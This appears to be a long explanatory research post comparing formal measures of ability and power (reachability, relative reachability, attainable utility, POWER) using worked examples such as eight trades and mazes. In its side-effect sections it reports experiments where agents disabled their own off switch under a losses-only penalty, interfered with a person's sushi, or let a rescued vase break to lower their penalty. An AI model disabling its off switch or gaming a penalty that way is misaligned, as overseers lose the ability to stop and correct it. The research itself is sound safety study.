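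Mark Brown, in *On the Logic of Ability* (1988), held that an agent is able to bring about a result only if some action open to the agent would produce it in every relevant case. This excludes the darts player, whose best throw usually misses, but still admits the stranger, since dialling the correct code opens the safe every time. John Horty and Eric Pacuit, in *Action Types in STIT Semantics* (2017), therefore distinguish causal ability from an epistemic kind that takes account of what the agent knows. The stranger lacks the epistemic kind because, for all the stranger knows, any given combination may be wrong, so none works in every relevant case.

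But requiring success in every case is too strict for many skills. A good baseball batter is able to hit the ball, even though he fails more often than not. In *Agents' Abilities* (2020), Romy Jaster proposes that an agent is able to do something if it succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to do it. What counts as sufficient varies with the context, and ability comes in degrees. This fits the example of the eight trades, where the newborn and the carpenter can both attempt to make a table but differ in how often they succeed.

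An agent also needs the opportunity to use an ability. In a 2003 paper, also called *Agents' Abilities*, Alfred Mele distinguishes general from specific ability using the example of a golfer sitting in an office, who is able to golf but can't do so there and then. A carpenter in a prison cell likewise keeps a general ability despite having almost no options. The stranger in front of the safe lacks the ability but has every option. Measuring only the agent's present situation may therefore miss the carpenter's skill, and measuring only skill would leave out the effect of being in prison.

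### Giving up options to influence others

The commenter who raised the case of the baby also described a buyer haggling over a used car. Buyer and seller would each accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. If the buyer can publicly commit to paying no more than $5,000, and the seller can verify this, the seller's best remaining choice is to sell at $5,000. The buyer now has one acceptable whole-dollar price instead of 5,001, but gains $5,000 from the deal instead of the $2,500 they would have gained by splitting the difference at $7,500. Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

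The commitment works because somebody else reacts to it. In a world that doesn't react, a perfect decision-maker can never gain by losing an option, because it could always have left that option unused. People can gain even there if they don't trust their own later choices, which is why Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. The buyer trusts their own judgement well enough, and commits in order to change the seller's.

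Committing to a maximum price can also go wrong for the buyer. If the seller has already promised to take no less than $10,000, there is no sale and both gain nothing. A buyer who guesses the seller's minimum $100 too low also gets no car. The advantage disappears if the seller suspects that the buyer could still back out of the commitment.

Harris replied to the commenter with an example from the experiments with simonsdsuo, in which two agents moved around a maze and could not occupy the same cell. One agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, but it then had to stay there. When the agents were far-sighted enough, being in a position to trap the other added to an agent's POWER. In Harris's example, though, the agent did better by staying free to move than by carrying out the blockade.

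So the experiment supports a weaker claim than the story of the car. It shows that having the option to confine another agent can be valuable, while the car buyer gains by giving options up. The buyer's gain is still consistent with the rule that the set of open futures never grows. Buying the car for $5,000 was already one of the buyer's possible futures before the promise. The promise removes the futures in which the buyer pays more, so the seller no longer has a reason to hold out for a higher price.

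### The case for keeping options open

Two papers published in 1974 make the strongest case on the other side. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone and its true costs will become clearer later. Claude Henry studied the same kind of choice in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They found that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too readily, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect".

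Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or wait one period and decide then. Building now earns 2 in the first period. In the second period, a dam is worth 7, whenever it was built. An untouched valley will be worth either 12 or nothing in the second period, with equal probability, and the government will learn which before it decides again.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
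|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Never build | 0 | 6 on average | 6 |
| Wait, then choose | 0 | 12 or 7, so 9.5 on average | 9.5 |

The government should wait, because it can then keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam if it doesn't. A planner who compares only averages would build now, since the dam is worth 7 in the second period and the valley 6. An untouched valley gives the government an average of 9.5 in the second period if it learns the valley's value before choosing, but at most 7 if it doesn't, so the chance to learn is worth 2.5. Economists call this the quasi-option value. It exceeds the 2 that the government loses by waiting, but if an early dam brought in 3, the government should build at once.

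Waiting makes sense in this example only if the government expects to learn something and the valley will still be there in the second period. If the government expected to learn nothing, waiting would only lose it 2. Unlike the valley, a person's time passes whether or not they commit to anything. A twenty-year-old who puts off choosing a career until forty can still choose one, but has lost the careers that take thirty years.

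### A child's open future

The same disagreement arises over how to raise children. Joel Feinberg, in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), argued that adults must hold some of children's rights in trust until the children can use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so later. Feinberg applied the idea to schooling, including *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He thought that adults who educate a child for only one way of life make a choice that belongs to the future adult. He wanted children to enter adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

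Claudia Mills argues in "The Child's Right to an Open Future?" (2003) that nobody can keep every path open. Parents can give a child a little of everything or a deep immersion in a few things, and each choice rules out what the other would have given. A child who takes up a new instrument every term keeps every instrument available as an option but never learns to play one well. Rosati makes a related point about whole lives in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006). People have limited means and only one life, and some pursuits become impossible as they age, so they would satisfy few or none of their aims if they didn't select and order them to some extent.

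Child development also supports Mills, because waiting can remove options. Cunha and Heckman cite evidence that people who learn a second language before age twelve speak it, on average, without an accent, and that a child born with a cataract will be blind unless a surgeon removes it within the first year. Parents who put off such decisions until the child could take part would be making them by default.

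Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or caterpillars?*, imagines a more extreme case. Someone gives Erin pills that stop her from growing up, and at 55 she is still a child in body and mind, though well cared for. Most people would probably say that this has harmed her, even though she has hardly closed off any path by committing to another. Tomlin concludes more cautiously that if different standards of wellbeing apply to children and adults, we can't say Erin is worse off than she would have been as an adult. Whether or not she is worse off, she can do less than other people of 55.

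Defenders of Feinberg can give up the phrase "as many as possible" without giving up the right to an open future. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, not the greatest possible number. On this reading, parents may send a child to violin lessons every day, as long as the child also learns to read, to reason and to manage among people unlike the family. Feinberg's remedy for a closed future was more schooling, which takes time like any other training. He objected to adults using a child's early years to settle the child's later choices, and Mills's point about mastery doesn't justify that.

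How broad a preparation should be also depends on when the person finds out what they need, as a variation on the eight trades shows. Suppose a newborn will have to produce the work of one trade, chosen at random, and learns which one only late in life. Attempts before the news don't count. It could idle until then, train two steps in each of several trades, or master one trade before starting the next. These are its chances of success if it makes the best use of the steps that remain:

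| Preparation | News with 3 steps left | News with 1 step left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5% |
| Two steps in each of several trades | 46% | 5% |
| One trade at a time | 36% | 29% |

If the news comes with three steps left, a half-trained agent can still finish training in the right trade and make one attempt, so breadth is the best strategy even though the agent hasn't yet mastered any trade. With one step left, half-finished training is useless, and the agent can succeed only if it committed to the right trade before the news came. With five or more steps left, all three agents are certain to succeed, so the one that idled loses nothing by waiting.

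## Does reachability give credit for skill?

Reachability is close to a plain count of options, but it gives a target less weight the longer the agent needs to reach it. Training lets an agent reach many targets sooner, so reachability can rank a skilled adult above a newborn. Whether it does depends mostly on how much delay reduces a target's weight.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

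R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the policy π takes to get from x to y. An agent already at y scores 1, and an agent that can never get there scores 0. At γ = 0.9, a target that the agent is sure to reach in five steps scores 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the agent has an even chance of reaching the target at the next step and no chance afterwards, the target scores 0.45. The maximum means that the calculation looks for the best policy for each target separately.

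As γ approaches 1, γ^N approaches 1 for any finite N and stays at 0 if the agent never arrives. Undiscounted reachability is therefore the highest possible chance of ever reaching the target. Like POWER at γ = 1, it can't rise as the agent ages except by luck. When γ is below 1, reachability can rise without luck, because the older agent may be closer to the target. A single step whose outcome is certain can multiply reachability by at most 1/γ.

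### The eight trades

In the eight-trades example, the target for each trade is the set of all states in which the agent has attained that trade's goal, and N is the number of steps until it enters the set. Adding up the scores for the eight goals gives these totals:

| Discount factor | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 4.72 | 5.03 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.22 |

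At γ = 1, only the chance of success matters. The newborn can train in any trade for four steps and succeed on the fifth, so each goal scores 1. The adult has six steps left, which is enough to do the same in the seven trades it hasn't learned. The elder is certain to succeed in its own two trades, but it has time for only two untrained attempts in each of the other six. The chance that at least one of those two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, so the elder's total is 2 + 6 × 0.0975 = 2.59.

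At γ = 0.9, the newborn needs five steps to reach each goal and scores 8 × 0.9⁵ = 4.72. The adult can build a table in one step, so it scores 0.9 + 7 × 0.9⁵ = 5.03. The elder gets 0.9 for each of its two trades and 0.083 for each of the others.

At γ = 0.5, a goal five steps away keeps only 3% of its weight, so an agent that hasn't learned a trade no longer does best by training. It does better by attempting the goal at every step and relying on luck. This policy is worth about 0.048 to the newborn, 0.047 to the adult and 0.037 to the elder. A mastered trade is worth 0.5, so the agents rank by how many trades they have mastered.

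The adult ranks above the newborn at every discount factor γ below 1. The elder ranks above the newborn when γ is below about 0.75, and above the adult as well when γ is below about 0.68. So the same formula can rank the elder first or last, depending on γ.

The adult's lead at γ = 0.9 comes entirely from carpentry, where the adult scores 0.90 and the newborn 0.59. The newborn's score is the adult's 0.90 multiplied by 0.9⁴, the discount for four steps of training. So, as with POWER, the newborn gets most of the credit for a skill it hasn't acquired yet.

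The discount can represent the chance of survival instead of impatience. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, interpret γ as the probability that the process doesn't end at a given step. On this reading, a newborn at γ = 0.9 has a 59% chance of living long enough to train and build the table. The adult ranks higher because it has already survived the training, which seems a better reason than assuming that newborns are impatient.

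Each total counts every goal as if it were the only one the agent wanted. An adult with six steps left can't attain all eight goals in one life, though its undiscounted total is 8. Each of the three agents can be sure of attaining two goals before it dies, but no more. The newborn can train and succeed in two trades in exactly ten steps, the adult can build a table and then learn one more trade, and the elder can use the two trades it has. The number of pairs of trades they can choose from falls with age.

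### A deadline instead of a discount

A deadline also makes time matter. Each goal's score is then the best chance of attaining it within a fixed number of steps, with no penalty for delay before the deadline. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a finite window makes discounting unnecessary. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) adds the time remaining to the state to compute such chances, and Harris's death experiment would have to do the same.

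| Steps allowed | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 2.30 | 2.59 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 8 | 2.59 |

With one step allowed, the newborn has a 5% chance at each of eight goals, and these chances sum to 0.4. The adult is certain of one goal and the elder of two. The elder scores highest for deadlines of up to four steps and lowest for deadlines of five or more, when the other two have time to train. At those longer deadlines the newborn gets the same score as the adult, because the score doesn't depend on whether a table was built today or just in time.

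The jump at five steps shows how much the result depends on the deadline. The right deadline depends on the question being asked, which the formula can't determine. A short deadline is right for someone who needs a table this week, and the elder is then the most capable of the three. If they are choosing an apprentice instead, a longer deadline is right, and the newborn is as good as the adult.

Under a definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent has at least as much power in one situation as in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could bring about in the other. Becoming more reliable can therefore add power, even if no new outcome becomes possible. The comparison again depends on the time span. Over the next step, the adult carpenter can do everything the newborn can and can also produce a table for certain,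 but over a whole life, the newborn can do everything the adult can by first training as a carpenter.

### Relative reachability and side effects

Krakovna and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, had a different purpose in 2018. They wanted to stop an artificial agent from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without its designer having to list every possible accident. Their proposal, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state with a baseline state, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

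penalty = (1/|S|) · the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula measures how much harder the state has become to reach, and counts zero if it has become easier. The agent subtracts the average loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, from its task reward.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four states. With both vases whole, all four states are reachable. After the agent breaks one, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and a penalty of 3/4. A simpler penalty that measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, because neither change can be undone. An agent under that penalty has no reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first.

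They tested three baselines in small grid worlds: the state where the agent started, the state that would have resulted if it had never acted, and the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its latest action. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with 20 repetitions of each set-up. With discounting and only losses counted, relative reachability led to these behaviours:

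| World | Starting state | Never acted | Skipped latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a conveyor belt, about to be eaten by a person | takes the sushi off the belt | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Vase on a conveyor belt, which the agent should rescue | rescues it | rescues it, then puts it back | rescues it |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | avoids the corner | avoids the corner | avoids the corner |

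In the sushi world, the person's meal makes the starting state unreachable, so if that state is the baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent the meal. In the vase world, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Once the agent has collected its reward for rescuing the vase, it can reduce the penalty by letting the vase break. The simpler penalty failed in the box world with every baseline because the agent had to move the box, and moving it in either direction was irreversible, so the agent always received the maximum penalty.

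### What the penalty leaves out

When applied to training, relative reachability counts what the adult gave up and ignores what it gained. Suppose we measure it over the 37 combinations of trades that an agent in the eight-trades example could have mastered by the time it dies. The baseline is an agent of the adult's age that spent its first four steps on untrained attempts. With six steps left, the baseline agent can still end with no trade or any one of the eight, which makes nine combinations. The adult carpenter can reach eight combinations, all of which include carpentry. The only combination both agents can reach is carpentry alone.

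So the adult has lost eight combinations and gained seven. Its undiscounted penalty is 8/37, or 0.22, the same as if it had gained none. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that counts gains as well as losses as deviations from the baseline. Under that version the adult's penalty would be 15/37, or 0.41, so being able to learn a second trade would increase its penalty.

If the targets are the eight goals instead of the final combinations, and γ is 0.9, the adult does better than the baseline agent at carpentry and equally well at everything else. The penalty is then zero, the same as if the adult had learned nothing.

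A penalty for side effects has to discourage damage, but it doesn't have to reward self-improvement. If gains could cancel losses, an agent might break a vase and make up for it by unlocking a door. But in a further test, agents with the "never acted" baseline disabled their own off switch when the penalty counted only losses, and did not when it also counted gains.

In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, gains do earn credit. The agent receives a bonus for its ability to complete a future task, where each possible task is to reach one particular state. The bonus is proportional to the average of E[γ^N] over the tasks. Dividing the eight-trades totals by eight gives the same kind of average: at γ = 0.9, it is 0.59 for the newborn, 0.63 for the adult and 0.29 for the elder. An agent with this bonus would have a reason to learn a trade.

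An agent with the plain bonus would also have a reason to take a person's dinner, because a future task might involve the food. In the experiments, this agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode. The researchers therefore capped the credit for each task at what the agent could have achieved by default, and the interference stopped. In worlds without chance, the capped bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They removed the credit for gains on purpose, because an agent pursuing the score would otherwise have a reason to interfere. Someone who only wants to compare a newborn with an adult can leave the cap out.

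Later work has also used relative reachability mainly to think about losses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by whether they can be reversed, and cites relative reachability as a precedent for controlling side effects.

### Whose policy reaches the target?

All the eight-trades totals so far treat training as part of the state. In the other version, skill is a habit of choosing the right one of twenty cuts, and the best policy makes that cut at once. Every goal is then one step away, so newborn, adult and elder all score 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 at γ = 0.9. Their scores stay equal under any discount factor or deadline, because the measure doesn't depend on what the agent would actually do.

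The 2018 experiments came closer to measuring what an agent had learned, though only as a by-product. Since the agent didn't know the true reachabilities, the program first set its estimates of reachability between different states to zero, then updated them whenever the agent made a new move. The estimates rose as the agent explored, while the true values stayed the same. They measured how much of the world the agent had mapped, which is one kind of skill, but they were a poor measure of physical skills such as cutting a joint steadily.

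Using the agent's own policy instead of the best one isn't enough to make a measure give credit for skill. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) counts the states an agent can reach within n steps by following its own policy. It also uses a short-range substitute, the entropy of the agent's choice of next action. That entropy would rank a beginner who chooses evenly among twenty cuts (4.3 bits) above a master who always makes the right one, as with the stranger and the owner of the safe.

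Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted to train a helper to increase another agent's choice without knowing that agent's goal. In one foraging game, the other agent's average entropy was 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a partner that acted at random. It also collected far more food with the cooperative partner. But the agent had finished learning before the comparison, so the result shows that the measure can detect better circumstances and doesn't test whether the measure can detect greater skill.

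To detect skill, a measure has to depend on what the agent would do if it had a particular goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026) do this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* by measuring how well a person could attain a goal. Their formula is nearly the same as the one for reachability, but it uses a model of how the person would behave when pursuing that goal instead of the best possible policy. They call the measure a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

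In the version with twenty cuts, at γ = 0.9, a master scores 0.90 for carpentry. A newborn that guesses at each of its ten attempts scores 0.25. If the model predicts that the newborn would practise for four steps first, and tracks that practice, the newborn scores 0.59, the same as when training was part of the state. This measure can therefore reflect skill in either version of the example, but the newborn's score is only as accurate as the prediction of whether it would practise.

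### Arriving and staying

An early version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* raises a different objection, that reachability doesn't distinguish passing through a state from being able to stay there. Suppose two buildings each have three rooms in a one-way loop. In the first, the agent has to move on at every step, and in the second it may also stay where it is. From any room, reachability scores that room 1, the next γ and the last γ², so both buildings have the same total, 2.71 at γ = 0.9. But an agent that likes one room best can settle there in the second building, while in the first it can spend only a third of its time there. POWER does distinguish the two buildings. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.5 in the first and approaches 0.75 in the second as γ approaches 1.

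The appendix to the 2018 paper contains a variant that would also detect this, although Krakovna and colleagues introduced it for very large worlds, where an agent may never reach an exact state. At every step, it scores how similar the agent's state is to the target. If only an exact match counts, the score for the next room at γ = 0.9 is 0.90 where the agent can stop and 0.33 where it can't. The paper states that the exact-match version is equivalent to ordinary reachability, but the proof assumes that the agent stays at the target once it arrives.

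Engineers who design vehicle controllers treat reaching a target and staying there as separate problems. A car that enters a parking space too fast, for example, won't stop inside it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) first compute the part of the target region where a controller can keep the system indefinitely, despite any disturbance within set limits, and then use that smaller region as the target. Reachability can therefore account for staying if the modeller chooses a target where the system can be kept.

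Ruiz-Serra and colleagues go further and define a goal as a set of whole trajectories, so never entering a room can also be a goal. This definition makes no difference in the eight-trades example, where one finished table is enough. It would matter for a goal such as keeping a bakery in business for three steps, because a beginner who baked a good first loaf by luck would reach the state of having baked well but probably fail at the next attempt.

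## Does attainable utility give credit for skill?

Reachability measures whether an agent can attain a goal and how soon, but not how much it can get done. If the goal is one finished table, a carpenter with time to make six tables scores no higher than a carpenter with time to make one. Attainable utility is the most reward an agent can expect from its present state under a given reward function. It can be higher for the first carpenter because a reward function can give reward for every table.

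Suppose the eight-trades example has eight reward functions, each of which pays 1 for every successful piece of work in one trade. A newborn that wants tables should train for four steps and then build six. The adult carpenter can build six straight away, but in any other trade it has to train first and then has time for only two pieces. The elder can produce two pieces in each of its own trades, and expects 0.1 of a piece in each of the others from two untrained attempts. The eight values add up to these totals:

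| Discount factor | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 22.1 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.33 | 1.73 |

Reachability put the adult above the newborn at every discount factor γ below 1. Attainable utility puts the newborn ahead whenever γ is above about 0.71, because a long life counts for more when a goal has no upper limit. The adult's advantage is four extra tables at steps 1 to 4, and the newborn's is four extra pieces in each of the eight trades at steps 7 to 10. The newborn's extra work is eight times as much but comes six steps later, so the two advantages balance when 8γ⁶ = 1.

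### A penalty that treats learning as impact

Like relative reachability, attainable utility has served as the basis of a penalty for side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* calls the method attainable utility preservation, and tests it in small grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

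penalty(s, a) = the sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent subtracts a multiple of the penalty from the reward for its task. The penalty uses absolute values, so a gain reduces this total as much as a loss of the same size.

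The method penalises gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it with almost no attainable utility for any goal. Disabling the switch raises attainable utility for nearly every goal and lowers it for none, so a penalty on losses alone gives the agent no reason to leave the switch in place. A version of the method that counted only losses failed the thesis's off-switch test.

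The same rule also penalizes learning. Suppose agents in the eight-trades example can also idle, and take the eight reward functions above at γ = 0.9. A newborn that spends its first step training in carpentry can build tables at steps 5 to 10. If it idles first, it can build them only at steps 6 to 10. The difference is one table at step 5, worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The other seven values are the same in both cases, because the newborn uses up a step either way, so the penalty for the first training step is 0.59. The penalties for the next three are 0.66, 0.73 and 0.81. The total penalty for becoming a carpenter is therefore 2.79, although the agent ends up no worse at anything than if it had idled.

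General skills carry a larger penalty. A lesson that shortened the training for every trade by one step would have a penalty of 8 × 0.59, or 4.72. Turner made a similar point about software in a 2018 account of the method, writing that improving an algorithm for one task has much less impact than devising a powerful method of optimisation that helps with almost everything.

Turner also proved that an agent can't change how well it could do at its own goal without changing how well it could do at some other goal. If an action raises the chance of a result that counts toward the agent's goal, it also helps with any other goal that result counts toward. The proof guarantees a change for only one other goal and doesn't bound the size of that change, so it can't show that useful learning always carries a large penalty.

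Without the vertical bars, the same sum would give credit for training, since the only nonzero term in the carpentry example is a gain. But each Q_i assumes that the agent acts perfectly after its first move. In the twenty-cut version of the example, training therefore changes none of the Q_i values, so the penalty for learning a trade is zero.

### POWER step by step

POWER averages attainable utility over goals to give each state a single number. Suppose an agent is in a hall with a door to a garden, and can stay in either place as long as it likes. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward function gives the hall 0.3 and the garden 0.8.

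1. Find the optimal value. The agent should walk into the garden and stay there. It collects 0.3 now and 0.8 at every later step, with weights 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These weights add up to 9, so the value is 0.3 + 7.2 = 7.5.
2. Subtract the reward for the present state, because the agent had no control over where it started. That leaves 7.2.
3. Multiply by (1−γ)/γ, which is 1/9. The result is 0.8, on the scale of an average reward per step. Without this step, the values would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.
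4. Repeat the calculation for the other reward functions and take the average.

As a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V\*_R is the optimal value for reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions.

In this world, the third step always yields the higher of the two rewards, because the agent can be in the better place from the next step onwards, so POWER is the average of the best of two draws. If rewards are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance that all of n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the chance that the best one exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average best draw, which is 1 − 1/(n+1), or n/(n+1). An agent that can reach both the hall and the garden has a POWER of 0.67, which falls to 0.5 if someone locks the door.

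POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the places it reaches. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* works through a case where the agent can visit the second place but must then come straight back. An agent that prefers the garden now spends only every other step there. POWER in this case is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

### What POWER measures in a maze

In Harris's mazes, where each cell had a random reward between 0 and 1, short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions and far-sighted ones near the centre. Short-sighted agents had less POWER in corridors and the least at dead ends, with roughly the same POWER in all cells of the same type, wherever they were in the maze. The same shift occurred between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in a larger, more irregular maze of 220 cells.

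Harris also stated that POWER always increases as an agent becomes more far-sighted, but this isn't true of every world. It is true of these mazes because the agent may stay in any cell and keep collecting the reward there. Its later prospects are therefore never worse than its present reward, and giving them more weight can't lower the score. In the hall with the garden that the agent must leave at once, however, POWER falls from 0.67 when γ is near 0 to 0.58 when γ is near 1. In the nine rooms that end in death, it falls from 0.90 to 0.50. So if a patient adult and an impatient child have different scores, the difference may come from the discount factor alone.

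The maze results match everyday ideas about being well placed. Someone who wants to be ready for anything in the next minute should stand at a junction, and someone planning for the next hour should stand in the middle. But Harris's agents had perfect knowledge of the maze. A person lost in the middle is also on a cell with high POWER, yet may take a long time to find the exit.

### Two agents in the same place

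In informal writing, Turner says that how an event affects an agent depends on the agent's capabilities, goals, position and knowledge. POWER accounts for goals and position, but it accounts for capabilities and knowledge only if the modeller includes them in the state.

Turner also proved that in a world with finitely many states and no chance events, the optimal values for all reward functions contain the same information as a map of which states lead to which, apart from the states' labels. A measure calculated only from these values therefore can't reflect how well an agent knows the map. POWER is such a measure, so it is the same for a taxi driver and a tourist on the same street corner.

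*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges the problem in an appendix. Some policy has the paper's reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but that does not mean the reader has the power to win the lottery. The appendix then describes a small world with the same feature. An agent at the start has an enormous number of actions, a one followed by ten billion zeros. Half lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

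An agent that tries actions at random in a simulator will soon learn how to reach both final states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare ones. POWER still counts all five as available. At γ = 1, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the starting state's POWER is the average of the best of five draws, about 0.83.

### Policy-limited POWER

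The appendix proposes a second measure, which replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually produce. A function called pol describes the agent. It takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy, which is roughly the best plan the agent knows of for that goal. Policy-limited POWER is then

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1−γ) · E[V_R^π(s′, γ)], where π = pol(R, γ)

Here V_R^π is the value of following π, and s′ is the state after the agent's first move. The average covers reward functions and all chance events. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

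The appendix compares three agents at the start of the small world, all with γ = 1. The last two columns assume rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Agent | What it does | Policy-limited POWER | Ordinary POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | acts at random, whatever its goal | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Partly trained | picks the best of the three final states it can find | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Fully informed | picks the best of all five | 0.83 | 0.83 |

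The untrained agent scores E[X], the average reward, because its behaviour is unrelated to its goal. All three agents have the same state, actions and five possible endings. At γ = 1, ordinary POWER can rise only by luck, but policy-limited POWER can rise from 0.50 to 0.83 without the agent moving.

Each additional final state an agent learns to reach adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.17, and the fifth adds 0.03. The gains shrink because the agent takes the best of several independent draws, and the best of four is usually good enough that a fifth adds little.

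An agent's knowledge also changes which state it should move to. Ordinary POWER is 0.67 on the left, which has two endings, and 0.75 on the right, which has three. For the partly trained agent, the left is still worth 0.67, but the right is worth only 0.50 because the agent can find just one ending there. Choosing by ordinary POWER would therefore send this agent right, even though left is better for it.

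A good position, such as the centre of a maze, is valuable only to an agent that can find its way to what it wants, so an agent that acts at random gets no benefit from it. If rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the random agent's policy-limited POWER is the same in every state, and Harris's maps would show a uniform 0.5.

The score can even fall below that of an untrained agent. Suppose a traveller choosing between two hotels has their addresses the wrong way round. The traveller always ends up at the worse one, which is worth 0.33 on average, whereas tossing a coin would be worth 0.5. Ordinary POWER, by comparison, is never below E[X].

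A reader's comment on Harris's post described a machine that is superhumanly good at making paperclips and hopeless at everything else. If it makes paperclips whatever goal anyone gives it, pol returns the same policy for every reward function, and its policy-limited POWER is E[X], no higher than if it acted at random. Policy-limited POWER averages skill over very many goals, so skill at a single goal has little effect on it.

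### Agents that fall short of the best

For a nearly perfect agent, policy-limited POWER and ordinary POWER are almost equal. If the agent's policy loses at most 0.02 per step compared with the best policy, whatever the goal, then its policy-limited POWER is at most 0.02 below its ordinary POWER. So ordinary POWER may be a good approximation of policy-limited POWER for a chess engine playing an endgame it has solved, but not for a newborn.

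An early version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* says that its results are ill-suited to learned policies that are only close to optimal. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later showed that many imperfect decision-makers also tend to seek power. In their Pac-Man example, the agent can die at once, or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three results. An agent that maximises utility survives in the four where a fruit has the highest utility and dies in the other two. An agent that picks a result at random also survives two times in three.

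Their proof depends on whether a change of settings can redirect the agent from the smaller set of results to the larger one. They call such an agent retargetable. It need not be competent, as the random agent shows, but competence often determines whether a learning algorithm is retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets an agent out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere cannot draw it out. With algorithms that explore better, changing the rewards can redirect an agent from a key in the first room to a sword several rooms away.

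Turner and Tadepalli extend the theory to unskilled agents but don't measure their skill, because they still rate each state by its average optimal value. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that can't leave the first room therefore has the same POWER as one that can complete the game. Policy-limited POWER would differ between them, because it averages the best value each agent can reach with the policies it can carry out. Suppose one agent can finish only empty-handed or with a key, and another can also finish with a sword or with both items. If the value of each of these four results is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the first agent scores 0.67 and the second 0.80.

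### When the newborn still comes first

Using the agent's own policy isn't always enough to put the adult ahead. Suppose that each agent in the eight-trades example, given a goal, attempts it at every remaining step and never trains. The newborn then has ten attempts at 5% each, which give it a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The adult is certain of a table and has a 26% chance at each of the other seven goals. Adding up the chances, each discounted for delay, gives these totals:

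| Discount factor | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.59 |
| 0.95 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.96 | 2.22 | 2.30 |

Over a whole life without discounting, the newborn scores higher even though it never learns, because it has more time to get lucky. At γ = 0.9, the order reverses.

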